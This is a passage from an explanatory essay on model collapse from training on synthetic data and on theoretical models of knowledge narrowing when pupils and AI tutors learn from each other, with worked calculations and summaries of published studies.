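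Under replacement, the second model sees only those 100. Their average is the first estimate plus a fresh random error, so m₂ = m₁ + e₂, and after k generations

mₖ = 40 + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ.

The errors are independent, so after k generations their variances add up to k × σ²/n. After ten generations the variance is 10 times that of the first, and the typical error is 6.3 words.

Under accumulation, model k averages all k batches. The first k − 1 batches have the average mₖ₋₁, since that is how the previous model got its estimate, and the new batch has the average mₖ₋₁ + eₖ. So

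mₖ = [(k − 1)mₖ₋₁ + mₖ₋₁ + eₖ] / k = mₖ₋₁ + eₖ/k.

The error added in generation k is divided by k, so its variance is divided by k². The total variance after k generations is (σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²). After ten generations the sum is 1.55, and the typical miss is 2.5 words. The infinite sum is π²/6, or about 1.645, so the variance never exceeds 1.65 times that of the first generation.

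Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the same result for linear regression, where a model fits a line or plane to data, and extended earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues on replacement. They also describe a halfway rule, in which each generation trains only on synthetic data but the amount grows each round, from n samples to 2n, then 3n and so on. After k rounds, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which grows slowly but without limit. The table compares these rules with a fourth in which every batch is human data.

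| Training data for generation k | Variance after 2 generations | After 10 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only (replacement) | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| k batches, all from the previous model | 1.5 | 2.93 | 5.19 | None |
| First human batch plus all synthetic batches (accumulation) | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.645 |
| k batches, all human | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

*Variance of the estimate, as a multiple of the first generation's.*

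To test whether real networks behave like the formula, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation of models then wrote a new collection of the same size. Error on held-out stories rose at every model size when the new stories replaced the old ones, and it rose faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1.0. When the new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed level or fell. Giving the replacement models as much data as the accumulating ones slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, as the halfway rule would suggest.

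GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so even the "real" text in this experiment was synthetic. The result shows that accumulation keeps models close to their first dataset, whoever wrote it. Human writing is much more varied than stories at a kindergarten reading level, so the experiment cannot show how well models would preserve that variety.

An experiment with pictures of faces is a better guide to rare material. When generated images replaced the old data, the faces ended up nearly identical. When generated images were added to the old data, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and the faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost glasses and accessories. A teacher would fear a similar loss of unusual methods for solving a problem. Gerstgrasser and colleagues add that an earlier experiment, with a different type of model and a much smaller set of images, had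 found rapid decline even when the old data was kept.

### What counts as collapse

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "model collapse", for which Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four definitions in the literature. Some researchers mean error that grows without limit, some mean output that shrinks to one or a few typical cases, some mean output that drifts towards a uniform distribution, and others mean the growth of oddities that earlier models introduced. The second and third can move entropy, a measure of variety, in opposite directions. A tutor that sets only "solve for x" problems has lost variety, but one whose output has drifted towards a uniform distribution would have higher entropy than the human curriculum and would set many problems no teacher would choose.

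*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) uses another definition, under which a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. The paper refers readers to Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) for a full comparison of definitions. The last two rows of the table show how much the choice matters. After ten generations, the accumulating model has 1.55 times the first model's variance, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues would count as avoiding collapse. A model trained on ten human batches would have 0.1 times the first model's variance. The accumulating model's variance is 15.5 times as high as that, and the ratio keeps growing, so by Wu and colleagues' wording it has collapsed.

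For human knowledge, the comparison with human data seems more useful, because the harm may consist of things that later models never learn. When data accumulates, the tenth model has ten times as much data as the first but performs slightly worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly cites work in which models trained on accumulated synthetic data ended up worse than a model trained only on real data. It also describes combining the real data with only the newest synthetic batch, which avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to the progressive loss of information about the real data, which raises the question of how much real data would be enough.

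Dohmatob and colleagues have taken the most pessimistic view, that even a tiny synthetic share does lasting harm. Xie and Hu repeat the claim in their review and add that larger models are more prone to the problem. A small calculation shows how the first claim could be true. Suppose 1% of the explanations in a growing dataset come from an old model whose explanations are 10 words too short. The average is then 0.1 words too low however much data arrives. Random error is larger than this shortfall until the dataset reaches 40,000 explanations, after which more data of the same mixture hardly helps. The harm is a limit on improvement, and a small one in this example, but a developer who expects ever larger datasets to keep improving results would reach it.

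### Mixed data and models that learn from each other

The calculation assumes that the old model never improves. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied the case where it does. In each round, new human and synthetic text joins everything collected before, and the developer cannot tell the two apart. Let α be the human share of each round's new text. Suppose that a model trained on n samples of human data alone would be at most a constant times n^−p from the truth. When estimating an average, p is 1/2. Wang and colleagues proved that after t rounds the distance is at most a constant times t^−min(p, α), with an extra logarithmic factor when p and α are equal.

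In the example of the average, synthetic texts repeat the current error and human texts do not, so round t removes a fraction α/t of the error and adds some noise. Over many rounds, these reductions compound into a decline of t^−α. If more than half the text is human, the typical error halves when the number of rounds quadruples, just as it would with human text alone. If a quarter is human, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds, and if a tenth is human, it takes 1,024 times as many. The Pew Research Center's estimate for recent web pages would put the human share somewhere below two-thirds, but still above half.

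This is the most reassuring of the theoretical results, but its guarantee takes longest to cover rare material. Total variation, a common measure of the distance between two distributions, is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. At a distance of 0.01, a kind of problem that makes up 1% of human writing could be missing altogether. If a quarter of the text is human, making the guaranteed distance ten times smaller would take 10,000 times as many rounds. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Briesch and colleagues, who trained language models repeatedly on a mixture of new human text and synthetic text. The output stayed coherent but became less varied.

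On the web, many models train on one another's output. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network, with an arrow from each source to each model that trains on it. Sources with no incoming arrows, such as collections of natural data, are stable. A model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from any model that has no path back to a stable source.

Suppose one company retrains its tutor only on that tutor's output, and a second company trains its tutor on textbooks plus the first tutor's output. The second tutor collapses too, despite its textbooks, because the first tutor's error grows without limit and keeps entering the second's training data. If the first company also trains on textbooks, neither tutor collapses. So a developer with good data still depends on how other developers train their models. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier result that models that all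 learn from each other can become more accurate and also more alike.

Retraining on generated data can also help. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* studies learners who each train on the output of the one before, a set-up that linguists use to explain how languages acquire regular structure. In deep linear networks, which are a simplified type, successive learners can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading. The theory still has to be extended to nonlinear networks, which include all current language models. The structured dataset may also be less varied than the one it replaced.

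### What current models show

AI companies choose, filter and rewrite their training data rather than using whatever their last model produced, and there is evidence that this helps. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han measured results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, so the gain is in answering common questions and may not extend to unusual knowledge.

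Models rewrite some of the text used to train other models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), predicted a "staircase of improvement" in which each model helps to produce the next one's training data. He expected a small model trained at the top of the staircase to be strong by the standards of the time, but thought it might score a little lower on a broad test of knowledge because it would not retain every detail of chemistry.

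The clearest public record of general improvement came in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained for chat or reasoning. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) notes that the test text is code the models had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity's decline went from about 2% a year to about 14%. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) then gave a curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls.

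If model collapse means error that rises from one generation to the next, these models have not collapsed. Loss fell fastest when the web held more AI-written text than ever. The slow years are not good evidence of collapse either. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes OpenAI's progress in that period mainly to later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests that two years of stored-up research and a delayed increase in computing power explain the sudden fall. Neither explanation involves synthetic text.

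The record is an imperfect measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's test set is small and that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have affected the scores. A larger problem for teaching is that the test text is OpenAI's own code, so a model could become much better at predicting it while its coverage of, say, regional history shrank. Kaplan adds that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Chatbots and tutors have been through that stage, which Sourati and colleagues linked to reduced stylistic variety.

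### How average loss can hide a loss of rare material

Even a test on all kinds of writing could miss the disappearance of rare material, because loss is averaged over tokens. Suppose 1 token in 100 is rare. An older model has a loss of 1.0 on common tokens and 3.0 on rare ones, for an average of 0.99 × 1.0 + 0.01 × 3.0 = 1.02. A newer model has losses of 0.9 and 6.0, for an average of 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 6.0 = 0.951. The newer model is better by the published average, but its probability of producing a rare token where one belongs has fallen from about 5% (a loss of 3.0) to about 0.25% (a loss of 6.0), a twentyfold drop.

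Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, since the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite. The average therefore cannot hide the complete disappearance of material that the test contains, but it can hide a large decline. In the example, the newer model's average would remain better until its loss on rare tokens reached 12.9, a probability of about 2.5 in a million. The test also has to contain the rare material, which is doubtful when the test set is small.

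The loss also describes a model's probabilities, but the text that pupils see depends on the output settings too. At a low temperature, a model might pose few explanation problems even if it gives them the correct probability. Evidence of narrowing would have to come from separate scores for rare topics and methods, or from collections of the models' actual output. Xie and Hu list early decline on rare subjects as a warning sign of collapse, along with falling entropy and fewer distinct phrases.

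### Text by people who learned from AI

In all these experiments and theorems, text is either human or synthetic. If a pupil learns from a chatbot why 4(x + 3) is not 4x + 3 and later explains it on a homework forum, the explanation fits neither category. A person wrote it, so even a perfect detector of synthetic text would not flag it, but its example and the order of its argument may have come from the chatbot.

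Pupils like this violate the assumptions behind the reassuring results. In Wu and colleagues' network, a natural source never learns from a model, so it has no incoming arrow. Wang and colleagues first assume that human text is a fair sample of the truth. They then prove that if the human text instead has the same bias in every round, the model converges to that bias as fast as it would otherwise have converged to the truth. If the bias fades over time, the model can recover. Neither case describes pupils who learn from the latest tutor, because their bias would change with the model's errors.

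The example of the average gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose people who learned from AI write explanations whose average length lies a fraction s of the way from the true average to the model's current estimate. Their text then corrects only 1 − s of the model's error, so the human share α in the formula becomes α(1 − s). If a quarter of the text is human and s is 0.6, the effective human share is a tenth, though a developer who counted human authors would still record a quarter. At that effective share, halving the typical error would take 1,024 times as many rounds, rather than 16 times as many.

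No one has measured s, and it probably differs between subjects and between pupils. Influence can also add variety, because a pupil who would otherwise have written no explanation contributes something new, whatever the source of the idea. A pupil's borrowed phrasing is an error if the model is supposed to match what people would have written without AI, but it is correct data if the model is supposed to match what people write now.

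Text from before ChatGPT's release avoids the problem, and any developer who has kept it has a stable source in the sense of Wu and colleagues, but it contains nothing people have learned since. Shumailov and colleagues expected data from genuine human interactions with language models to become more valuable as synthetic text spread. AI tutors' learning data are records of such interactions, but the people in them are learning from a model at the time. Testing a model on recent pupils' writing would not expose the problem, because its loss would fall if pupils came to write more as it predicts.

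## Theory: a population that learns from a model that learns from it

Since 2024, economists and computer scientists have built several mathematical models of a loop in which people learn from an AI model that trains on what they write. They did not fit any of these models to data about pupils, and the predictions range from mild convergence in writing style to the disappearance of shared knowledge.

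### Counting the same evidence twice

A population is locked in when it has settled on a belief that further evidence no longer changes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) works out when a language model and its users would lock each other in. Its equations could describe 100 pupils and an AI tutor, all estimating how many minutes of practice a topic needs before it sticks. In every round, each of the 101 gets a new, noisy measurement and adds it to a private average. The pupils report their overall beliefs to the tutor, which combines the reports and announces the result, and the pupils adjust their beliefs accordingly.

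A belief's precision is one divided by its variance, so a surer belief has a higher precision. Two independent beliefs combine by adding their precisions. The tutor counts only a fraction λ₁ of the precision that each pupil reports, and each pupil counts only a fraction λ₂ of the tutor's. Both sides mistakenly treat what they receive as independent evidence. The tutor's announcement already includes the pupil's own reading, but the pupil counts it again as new evidence, becomes surer without learning anything, and reports that surer belief to the tutor in the next round. Qiu and colleagues think real systems resemble this, since developers train on users' preferences as if the model had not influenced them, and users regard chatbots as neutral third parties.

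Suppose both weights are 0.1 and one pupil passes on one unit of precision. The tutor counts it as 0.1. Each of the 100 pupils then counts a tenth of that, or 0.01, so together they hold one unit of borrowed confidence, as much as the first pupil began with. In general, a round trip multiplies borrowed confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N is the number of agents including the model. Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone's belief converges to the truth with probability 1 if this product is at most 1, and with probability zero if it is greater. In this example N = 101 and the product is exactly 1, so beliefs still approach the truth but with too much confidence. Slightly more trust on either side would push the product above 1. In a larger group, less trust would be enough to do so, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member less weight as a group grows.

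Below the threshold, each echo of a reading is weaker than the last. At a product of 0.9, each reading ends up counting ten times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), but the average stays right because this happens to every reading. At 1.1, each echo is stronger than the last, so the oldest readings gain the most weight. Readings from the first ten round trips end up with 61% of all the weight, however many readings follow. Fresh evidence still arrives at a steady rate, but confidence grows exponentially.

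The theorem guarantees that the final belief is not exactly true, but the error may be small. In the school at 1.1, the errors in the 100 pupils' early readings largely cancel out, and the equations put the typical error in the final belief at about a fiftieth of the error in a single reading. Lock-in would do more harm if the early readings shared a mistake, which the model excludes by assuming independent errors. It would also do harm if the right answer later changed, because by then the pupils would hardly respond to new readings.

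Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 agents with opinions on each of four questions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. One question was whether population decline will be good for younger generations. The same model played an authority that the agents believed was an expert, although it only summarised their opinions. In each round, the agents read the summary and revised their views according to how much trust the researchers had assigned them. A larger model then rated every opinion from 0 to 1. On all four questions, the opinions clustered near 0.1 or 0.9, and the pattern held across eight runs.

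The theorem does not predict this drift to the extremes. In the equations, the shared belief is a weighted average of the evidence, so a group that starts evenly split should settle near the middle. On one question, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents' average belief started near 0.5 and was about 0.9 after 200 rounds. Something other than double counting must have caused the shift, perhaps the language model's own leanings or the way it summarises a divided group.

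The simulation also did not test whether the agents could change their minds again, since they received no new evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their evidence preliminary. They propose randomised experiments with people, partly because their analysis of real ChatGPT conversations could not rule out other causes. They also leave open how lock-in would interact with fact-checking, or with abilities that a model gains without learning from people.

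### How quickly the model updates

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study whether a model that pools everyone's beliefs brings a population closer to the best answer its members could reach together. They start from Morris DeGroot's standard account of social learning, in which each person repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of people they listen to. Everyone gets only one noisy signal about the truth, at the start, and the best possible answer is the plain average of those signals. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the belief the population settles on.

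An AI aggregator then joins the conversation. In each round it takes a weighted average of current beliefs, m, and moves its own output, a, towards it:

new a = ρa + (1 − ρ)m.

A high ρ means slow updating. Each person's next belief is a mixture of their contacts' beliefs and the aggregator's output, with weight β on the aggregator.

Suppose one school has 200 pupils and another has 100, and a pupil is five times as likely to talk to any given schoolmate as to any given pupil at the other school. The first school's signals average 1 and the second's average 0, so the best answer is 0.667. If pupils only talk to each other, their beliefs settle at 0.759, because pupils in the larger school hear their own side more often than its numbers justify. The table shows where beliefs settle with an aggregator that trains on the two schools in proportion to their size. The numbers come from applying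 the paper's formulas to this invented case.

| Aggregator | Both schools rely on it equally (β = 0.5) | Large school relies on it little (0.1), small school heavily (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 0.699 | 0.784 |
| Slow (ρ = 0.99) | 0.668 | 0.673 |

The fast aggregator helps when both schools rely on it equally. When mainly the small school uses it, the same aggregator with the same training weights is worse than having none. Its output follows current opinion, which already leans towards the large school, and this moves the small school's opinion in that direction while the large school hardly responds. Because a designer seldom knows exactly who talks to whom and who relies on the tool, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues looked for training weights that would reduce the learning gap at every level of reliance and across a range of segregation. They proved that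 a range of weights does this if the aggregator is slower than a threshold speed, but essentially none does if it is faster.

Changing the training weights is a limited remedy. In the two-school case, an aggregator that gives the large school more than 80% of the weight always makes learning worse, and the damage grows as the schools become more separate. Giving the small school extra weight, with modest reliance on the aggregator, helps when the schools are moderately separate. The extra weight overcorrects if the schools mix freely, and if they have too little contact, they can't correct the error that feeds back through the aggregator.

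The slow aggregator does well because its first output is made from everyone's original signals, before the pupils have influenced one another, and it then barely changes. This helps only while nothing new happens. At ρ = 0.99, the aggregator would need about 69 rounds to move halfway to a changed opinion, so in a subject where people make new discoveries, it would keep old answers in circulation.

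An aggregator's breadth matters as well as its speed. In a second version there are two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. A farming district might know about soil and a port about tides. Each topic has a local aggregator that trains only on the group that knows the topic, and that group relies on it more than the other does. These local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having none. Replacing them with one global aggregator that uses the same training weights for both topics worsens learning on at least one, because weights that suit soil do not suit tides. The comparison assumes that someone can tell which group is well informed. That may be easy for algebra, but on a disputed historical question, choosing the informed group may amount to choosing the answer.

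### When advice replaces effort

In both of these models, people receive information without effort. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) instead assumes that learning takes effort and that people choose how much of it to do. Its argument has four steps.

Doing a task well takes general knowledge, which many people can share, and knowledge of the case at hand. A doctor, for example, needs to understand both the disease and the patient. In the model, general knowledge has some use on its own, but knowledge of the case has none without general knowledge.

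Effort produces both kinds at once. A pupil who works out why 4(x + 3) is not 4x + 3 finishes tonight's homework and also gains an understanding of brackets that classmates and younger pupils can pick up. Each person's contribution to shared knowledge is too small to affect their own results, so nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work. Even before AI arrives, people therefore put in less effort than would be best for the group.

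AI advice about the particular case then replaces the part of learning that people had a private reason to do, so they do less of it. General knowledge leads them to do more, because a person who understands brackets gets more out of working on a particular problem.

Finally, the stock of general knowledge depends on effort. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar measure it as a precision, X, and let it go out of date as the world changes:

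next X = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + new knowledge)).

Σ² is the amount of change between one generation and the next. If Σ² is 0.1 and the stock of knowledge, X, is 1, a generation that makes no effort leaves its successors 0.91. Keeping the stock at 1 takes 0.11 units of new knowledge.

Whether the stock can vanish depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. At small values of X, halving the stock reduces the new knowledge needed to preserve it to about a quarter. It also reduces the reward for effort to about 71% of what it was. The elasticity of effort is the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%, and the stock keeps shrinking if this elasticity is above 4. With an elasticity of 2, effort halves, which is more than the quarter needed, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, so the stock shrinks again and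 the next generation has even less reason to learn.

If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of general knowledge settles at a positive level from any start above zero. More accurate advice lowers that level, but the stock approaches zero only as accuracy grows without limit. If the elasticity is above 4, the stock can settle at either a high level or zero, depending on where it starts. More accurate advice then raises the starting stock a society needs to avoid collapse. Beyond a critical accuracy, the high level disappears and the stock falls to zero from any start. The high level is still well above zero just before it disappears, so a small improvement in AI near that point could cause a large long-run loss of knowledge.

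Better advice also helps people directly. Under a mild condition on how much people know about their own case beforehand, long-run welfare therefore rises with accuracy up to some point and falls after it. The direct gains shrink as the advice improves, while each loss of general knowledge does more harm as the stock runs down. When very many people pool what they learn, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain, where α measures how steeply the burden of effort rises. An elasticity above 4 means that α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy would be more than 80% of the critical one. Anyone trying to hold AI at the best level would have little room for error in measuring either. Better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare in the model and makes collapse less likely.

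*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the model, stresses that collapse happens only if effort is elastic enough and that summaries often leave this condition out. The analysis by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar is purely theoretical and does not estimate the elasticity of real learners. An elasticity above 4 is demanding, since a 10% fall in the reward for studying would have to cut study by about a third or more. The threshold is even higher if contributions to general knowledge fall less than proportionally with effort. If a 1% fall in effort reduces a person's contribution by only 0.5%, collapse requires an elasticity above 8.

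In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects to how the model represents people. Each generation consists of identical individuals who live for one period, do not overlap with other generations, and learn only to solve their own problems. Nobody's main job is to maintain general knowledge. Robbins compares people who do that job to grandmothers, who, according to one line of evolutionary anthropology, helped human groups survive by devoting their later years to the young. Teachers, textbook writers and senior doctors do something similar for knowledge, and AI advice does not remove their reason for doing it. If even a few such people kept contributing when everyone else stopped, a knowledge stock of zero would no longer be a steady state.

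The mathematics supports Robbins on that point. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar reach the same conclusion in an extension where knowledge also comes from a source other than human effort, in their case AI systems. But in that extension, more accurate advice still lowers the long-run stock of knowledge. Adding grandmothers would turn a possible collapse into a decline to a level that depends on how much they contribute. The objection also assumes that their contribution holds steady. A school that buys an AI tutor and then hires fewer experienced teachers would reduce that contribution while pupils' effort was also falling.

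Fetzer thinks the model may be too optimistic, because markets already pay more for private predictions about individuals than for checking and sharing general knowledge (*Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*).

### A cheaper source that covers less

The range of what people know can shrink even when the total amount holds steady. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates changes in that range. It represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve with long tails, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, people choose whether to draw a sample from the whole curve, draw a cheaper one from AI, or do nothing. The AI samples come only from the middle. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the 100 most recent samples, and Peterson measures its distance from the truth on a scale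 from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

People in this model can correct the problem because each is rewarded according to how far their sample moves public knowledge towards the truth. Once everyone neglects the tails, a sample from the tails earns a larger reward, but people learn this only from past rewards. Public knowledge ended 0.09 from the truth with no discount on AI, 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount. People who updated faster on the rewards could offset a larger discount.

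The rest of the damage comes from turnover between generations. In the main version, newcomers arrive every ten rounds, take existing public knowledge to be all there is to know, and search only within it. Without turnover, the tails thinned and then stayed thin, which Peterson does not count as collapse. Pupils are the clearest case of such newcomers because they learn how wide a subject is from what others show them, and a pupil who has never seen a proof by contradiction does not know to look for one.

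The size of the effect depends heavily on how narrow the default AI is. It covers only what lies within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which leaves out about two-fifths of the curve. When Peterson let the AI reach two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. Current models seem to lose less than the default. GPT-5's answers had about 84% of the variety of claims in Google results, according to a count by Wright and colleagues, although variety of claims and share of a curve are different measures. Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, so figures based on it describe how the parts of the mechanism interact and do not forecast how much people will forget.

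### Shared and personal assistants

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study how writing style narrows. They represent an author's writing as a list of the rates at which the author uses features such as particular words or sentence forms. Each author has a fixed preferred style, but with repeated use of an assistant, the author's writing moves a fraction λ of the way from that style towards the assistant's. A larger λ means more conformity.

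If everyone uses one assistant whose style stays fixed, differences between authors shrink to 1 − λ of what they would have been. At λ = 0.5 they halve, and diversity, measured by average squared distance, falls to a quarter. If the company keeps retraining the assistant on its users' writing, and all users conform equally, their writing becomes just as uniform, but the common style moves. Most of the loss here comes from sharing one assistant. When authors conform to different degrees, retraining can also change diversity, and in the main simulations it caused a further drop.

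A personal assistant preserves more of the differences between people if it learns partly from its own user. If two-thirds of what it learns comes from that user and one-third from everyone, differences at λ = 0.5 shrink to 0.75 of their original size instead of 0.5. In simulations with 100 authors, final diversity, measured on a different scale, was about 0.057 when assistants learned only from the whole population and 0.171 when each learned only from its own user.

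Thejaswi and colleagues then let authors choose how much to conform. Authors gain from sounding like the assistant, because readers find its style clear and polished, and from standing out from one another. They lose by departing from their own style. Suppose these motives have weights of 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Each author does best by giving up half of their distinctiveness, but the group would do best if no one conformed. When one author becomes more typical, everyone else has less to stand out against, including an author who refuses to use the assistant. The price of monoculture is the diversity at the group's best outcome divided by the diversity that results when authors choose for themselves, which is 4 in this example. It equals 1 if nobody values standing out, in which case convergence is a useful standard, and it has no upper limit across all possible weights.

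The model covers the form of writing, not its content. The authors in it encounter only the assistant's language, whereas real pupils also read novels, argue with friends and copy older siblings. The model's exact formulas for the loss also assume that authors' styles differ from the assistant's in unrelated directions.

Personalisation looked more dangerous in the theory of performative power because it increased a firm's ability to steer its users. The two results are compatible, since a personal tutor could have great influence over each pupil and still leave pupils different from one another. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a model replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their formula, however, N is 2 when each user has their own model, so lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed 1. A pupil and a tutor that gave each other equal weight would each have to trust the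 other more than themselves, instead of a tenth as much. But a tutor with only one pupil to learn from may well give that pupil's reports a high weight.

### What enters from outside

These models differ most in what information can reach people from outside the loop. They also treat AI almost entirely as a way to pass on what people already know, although systems that can check their own results, for example in games or formal proof, also add knowledge.

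| Model | New information after the start | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | A noisy reading of the truth for every agent in every round | The truth, or a false belief if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1 |
| Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues | None | One shared belief, which gives some groups too much weight |
| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | What people's own effort uncovers; AI discovery in one extension | Less general knowledge, and none if effort is very elastic and advice accurate |
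| Peterson | Samples of the whole truth, at a higher price than AI's | Thin tails, which get thinner when generations turn over |
| Thejaswi and colleagues | None, though each author keeps a fixed preference | Less variety of style, least when assistants are personal |

A steady supply of new facts does not prevent lock-in in Qiu and colleagues' model. The threshold for lock-in depends only on trust and the number of users, so better experiments would bring the final belief closer to the truth but leave the group just as unable to revise it. It would help if someone discounted evidence that has already been through the loop. In Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues' model, new facts would weaken the case for slow updating. In Peterson's model, people can always reach the truth, but they stop making the effort to do so.

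AI discovery matters most in the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. With Σ² at 0.1, an AI that added 5 units of general knowledge each generation would keep the stock at 5 even if nobody studied. They expect such contributions in fields where a machine can verify the result, and warn that where checking is slow or costly, AI-made content tends to refer back to itself. Schools teach both kinds of subject. A geometry proof could be guaranteed correct, but an interpretation of a poem or an account of a town's history could not.

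Sustaining the public stock of knowledge in this way would not necessarily mean that people know more. In the equations, anything in the public stock is available to everyone without effort, so a theorem counts as general knowledge whether or not any pupil could follow its proof. This may be enough for a society's medicine or engineering, but it leaves out much of the problem of education, because a teacher's task is to help pupils learn what is in the public stock.

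### The closest model to a school

The model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar comes closest to schooling. In it, each generation inherits what earlier ones learned, and people get help that fits their own problems and choose how hard to work. A chatbot's correct answer to a homework question is the kind of advice in the model, and the shared knowledge at risk is what pupils would have learned by working out the answer themselves.

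Unlike pupils, however, its learners live for a single period, so effort can help them only with the task at hand. Most of the benefit of school learning comes later, in harder courses and in work, and a pupil who understands this has a reason to study even when accurate advice is available. It is unclear how strongly that reason motivates a thirteen-year-old doing homework in the evening.

Schools also limit how far effort can fall. Attendance is compulsory, teachers check work, and examinations without AI reward pupils who have practised. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar make a similar point about medicine, where minimum years of training make effort less elastic. If the same holds for schools, general knowledge could still decline, but the trap at zero would disappear. The AI in their model can only replace effort. An AI tutor that gives hints and holds back answers might draw more effort from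 a pupil than a textbook would.

The model also cannot show narrowing, because it represents general knowledge as a single quantity. Peterson's simulation includes a range of knowledge but no schools, teachers or effort over time. If each kind of problem had its own stock of knowledge, effort would fall most where AI advice was most accurate. A tutor that was more reliable at computation than at explanation would then discourage practice in computation first, the opposite of the drift in the algebra class. The direction in a real class would depend on whether the pupils or the tutor chose the work. None of these models includes a tutor that picks each pupil's next task from records of earlier ones.

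## Tests of the teaching material that models produce

The AI in Peterson's simulation could draw only on the middle of human knowledge. Researchers can check how closely real models resemble it by having them write the same kinds of problems and comments that teachers write, then comparing the two sets.

### Practice problems and comments on essays

The most detailed comparison comes from Tan and colleagues, whose study is the source of the algebra example. Their maths reference set contains 1,477 practice problems from Illustrative Mathematics, an open American curriculum. The problems cover 20 units, from grade 6 (about age eleven) to second-year algebra. For writing, they used 3,021 comments that 61 experienced English teachers had attached to passages in 448 school essays.

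They then gave the same jobs to six models. The strongest were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the other four were open-weight Llama and Qwen models, which anyone can download. For maths, a model received a summary of what a unit teaches and wrote one practice problem for it. For writing, it received an assignment and a student's essay and commented on particular passages.

Names and numbers can make similar problems look different, so Tan and colleagues also compared masked versions, in which labels replace these details. "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" and "Solve 4y + 7 = 31" become identical once masked. In the essay comments, they masked quotations from the student and any wording the comment supplied.

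The researchers kept only acceptable material, because nonsense can also look varied. A problem had to be understandable, solvable and relevant to its unit, and a comment had to be understandable, accurate and useful. Three small models judged each item, and the researchers settled the maths cases on which the judges disagreed, overturning the majority in 26% of them. The judges were harsher on teachers' comments, rating 89% as accurate, compared with 100% of GPT-5.2's. They also often rejected kinds of comment that models seldom write, such as a teacher's remark that a detail in an essay was "so cute". Rejections like these would make the human set look less varied than it is, so they cannot explain why the models' material was narrower.

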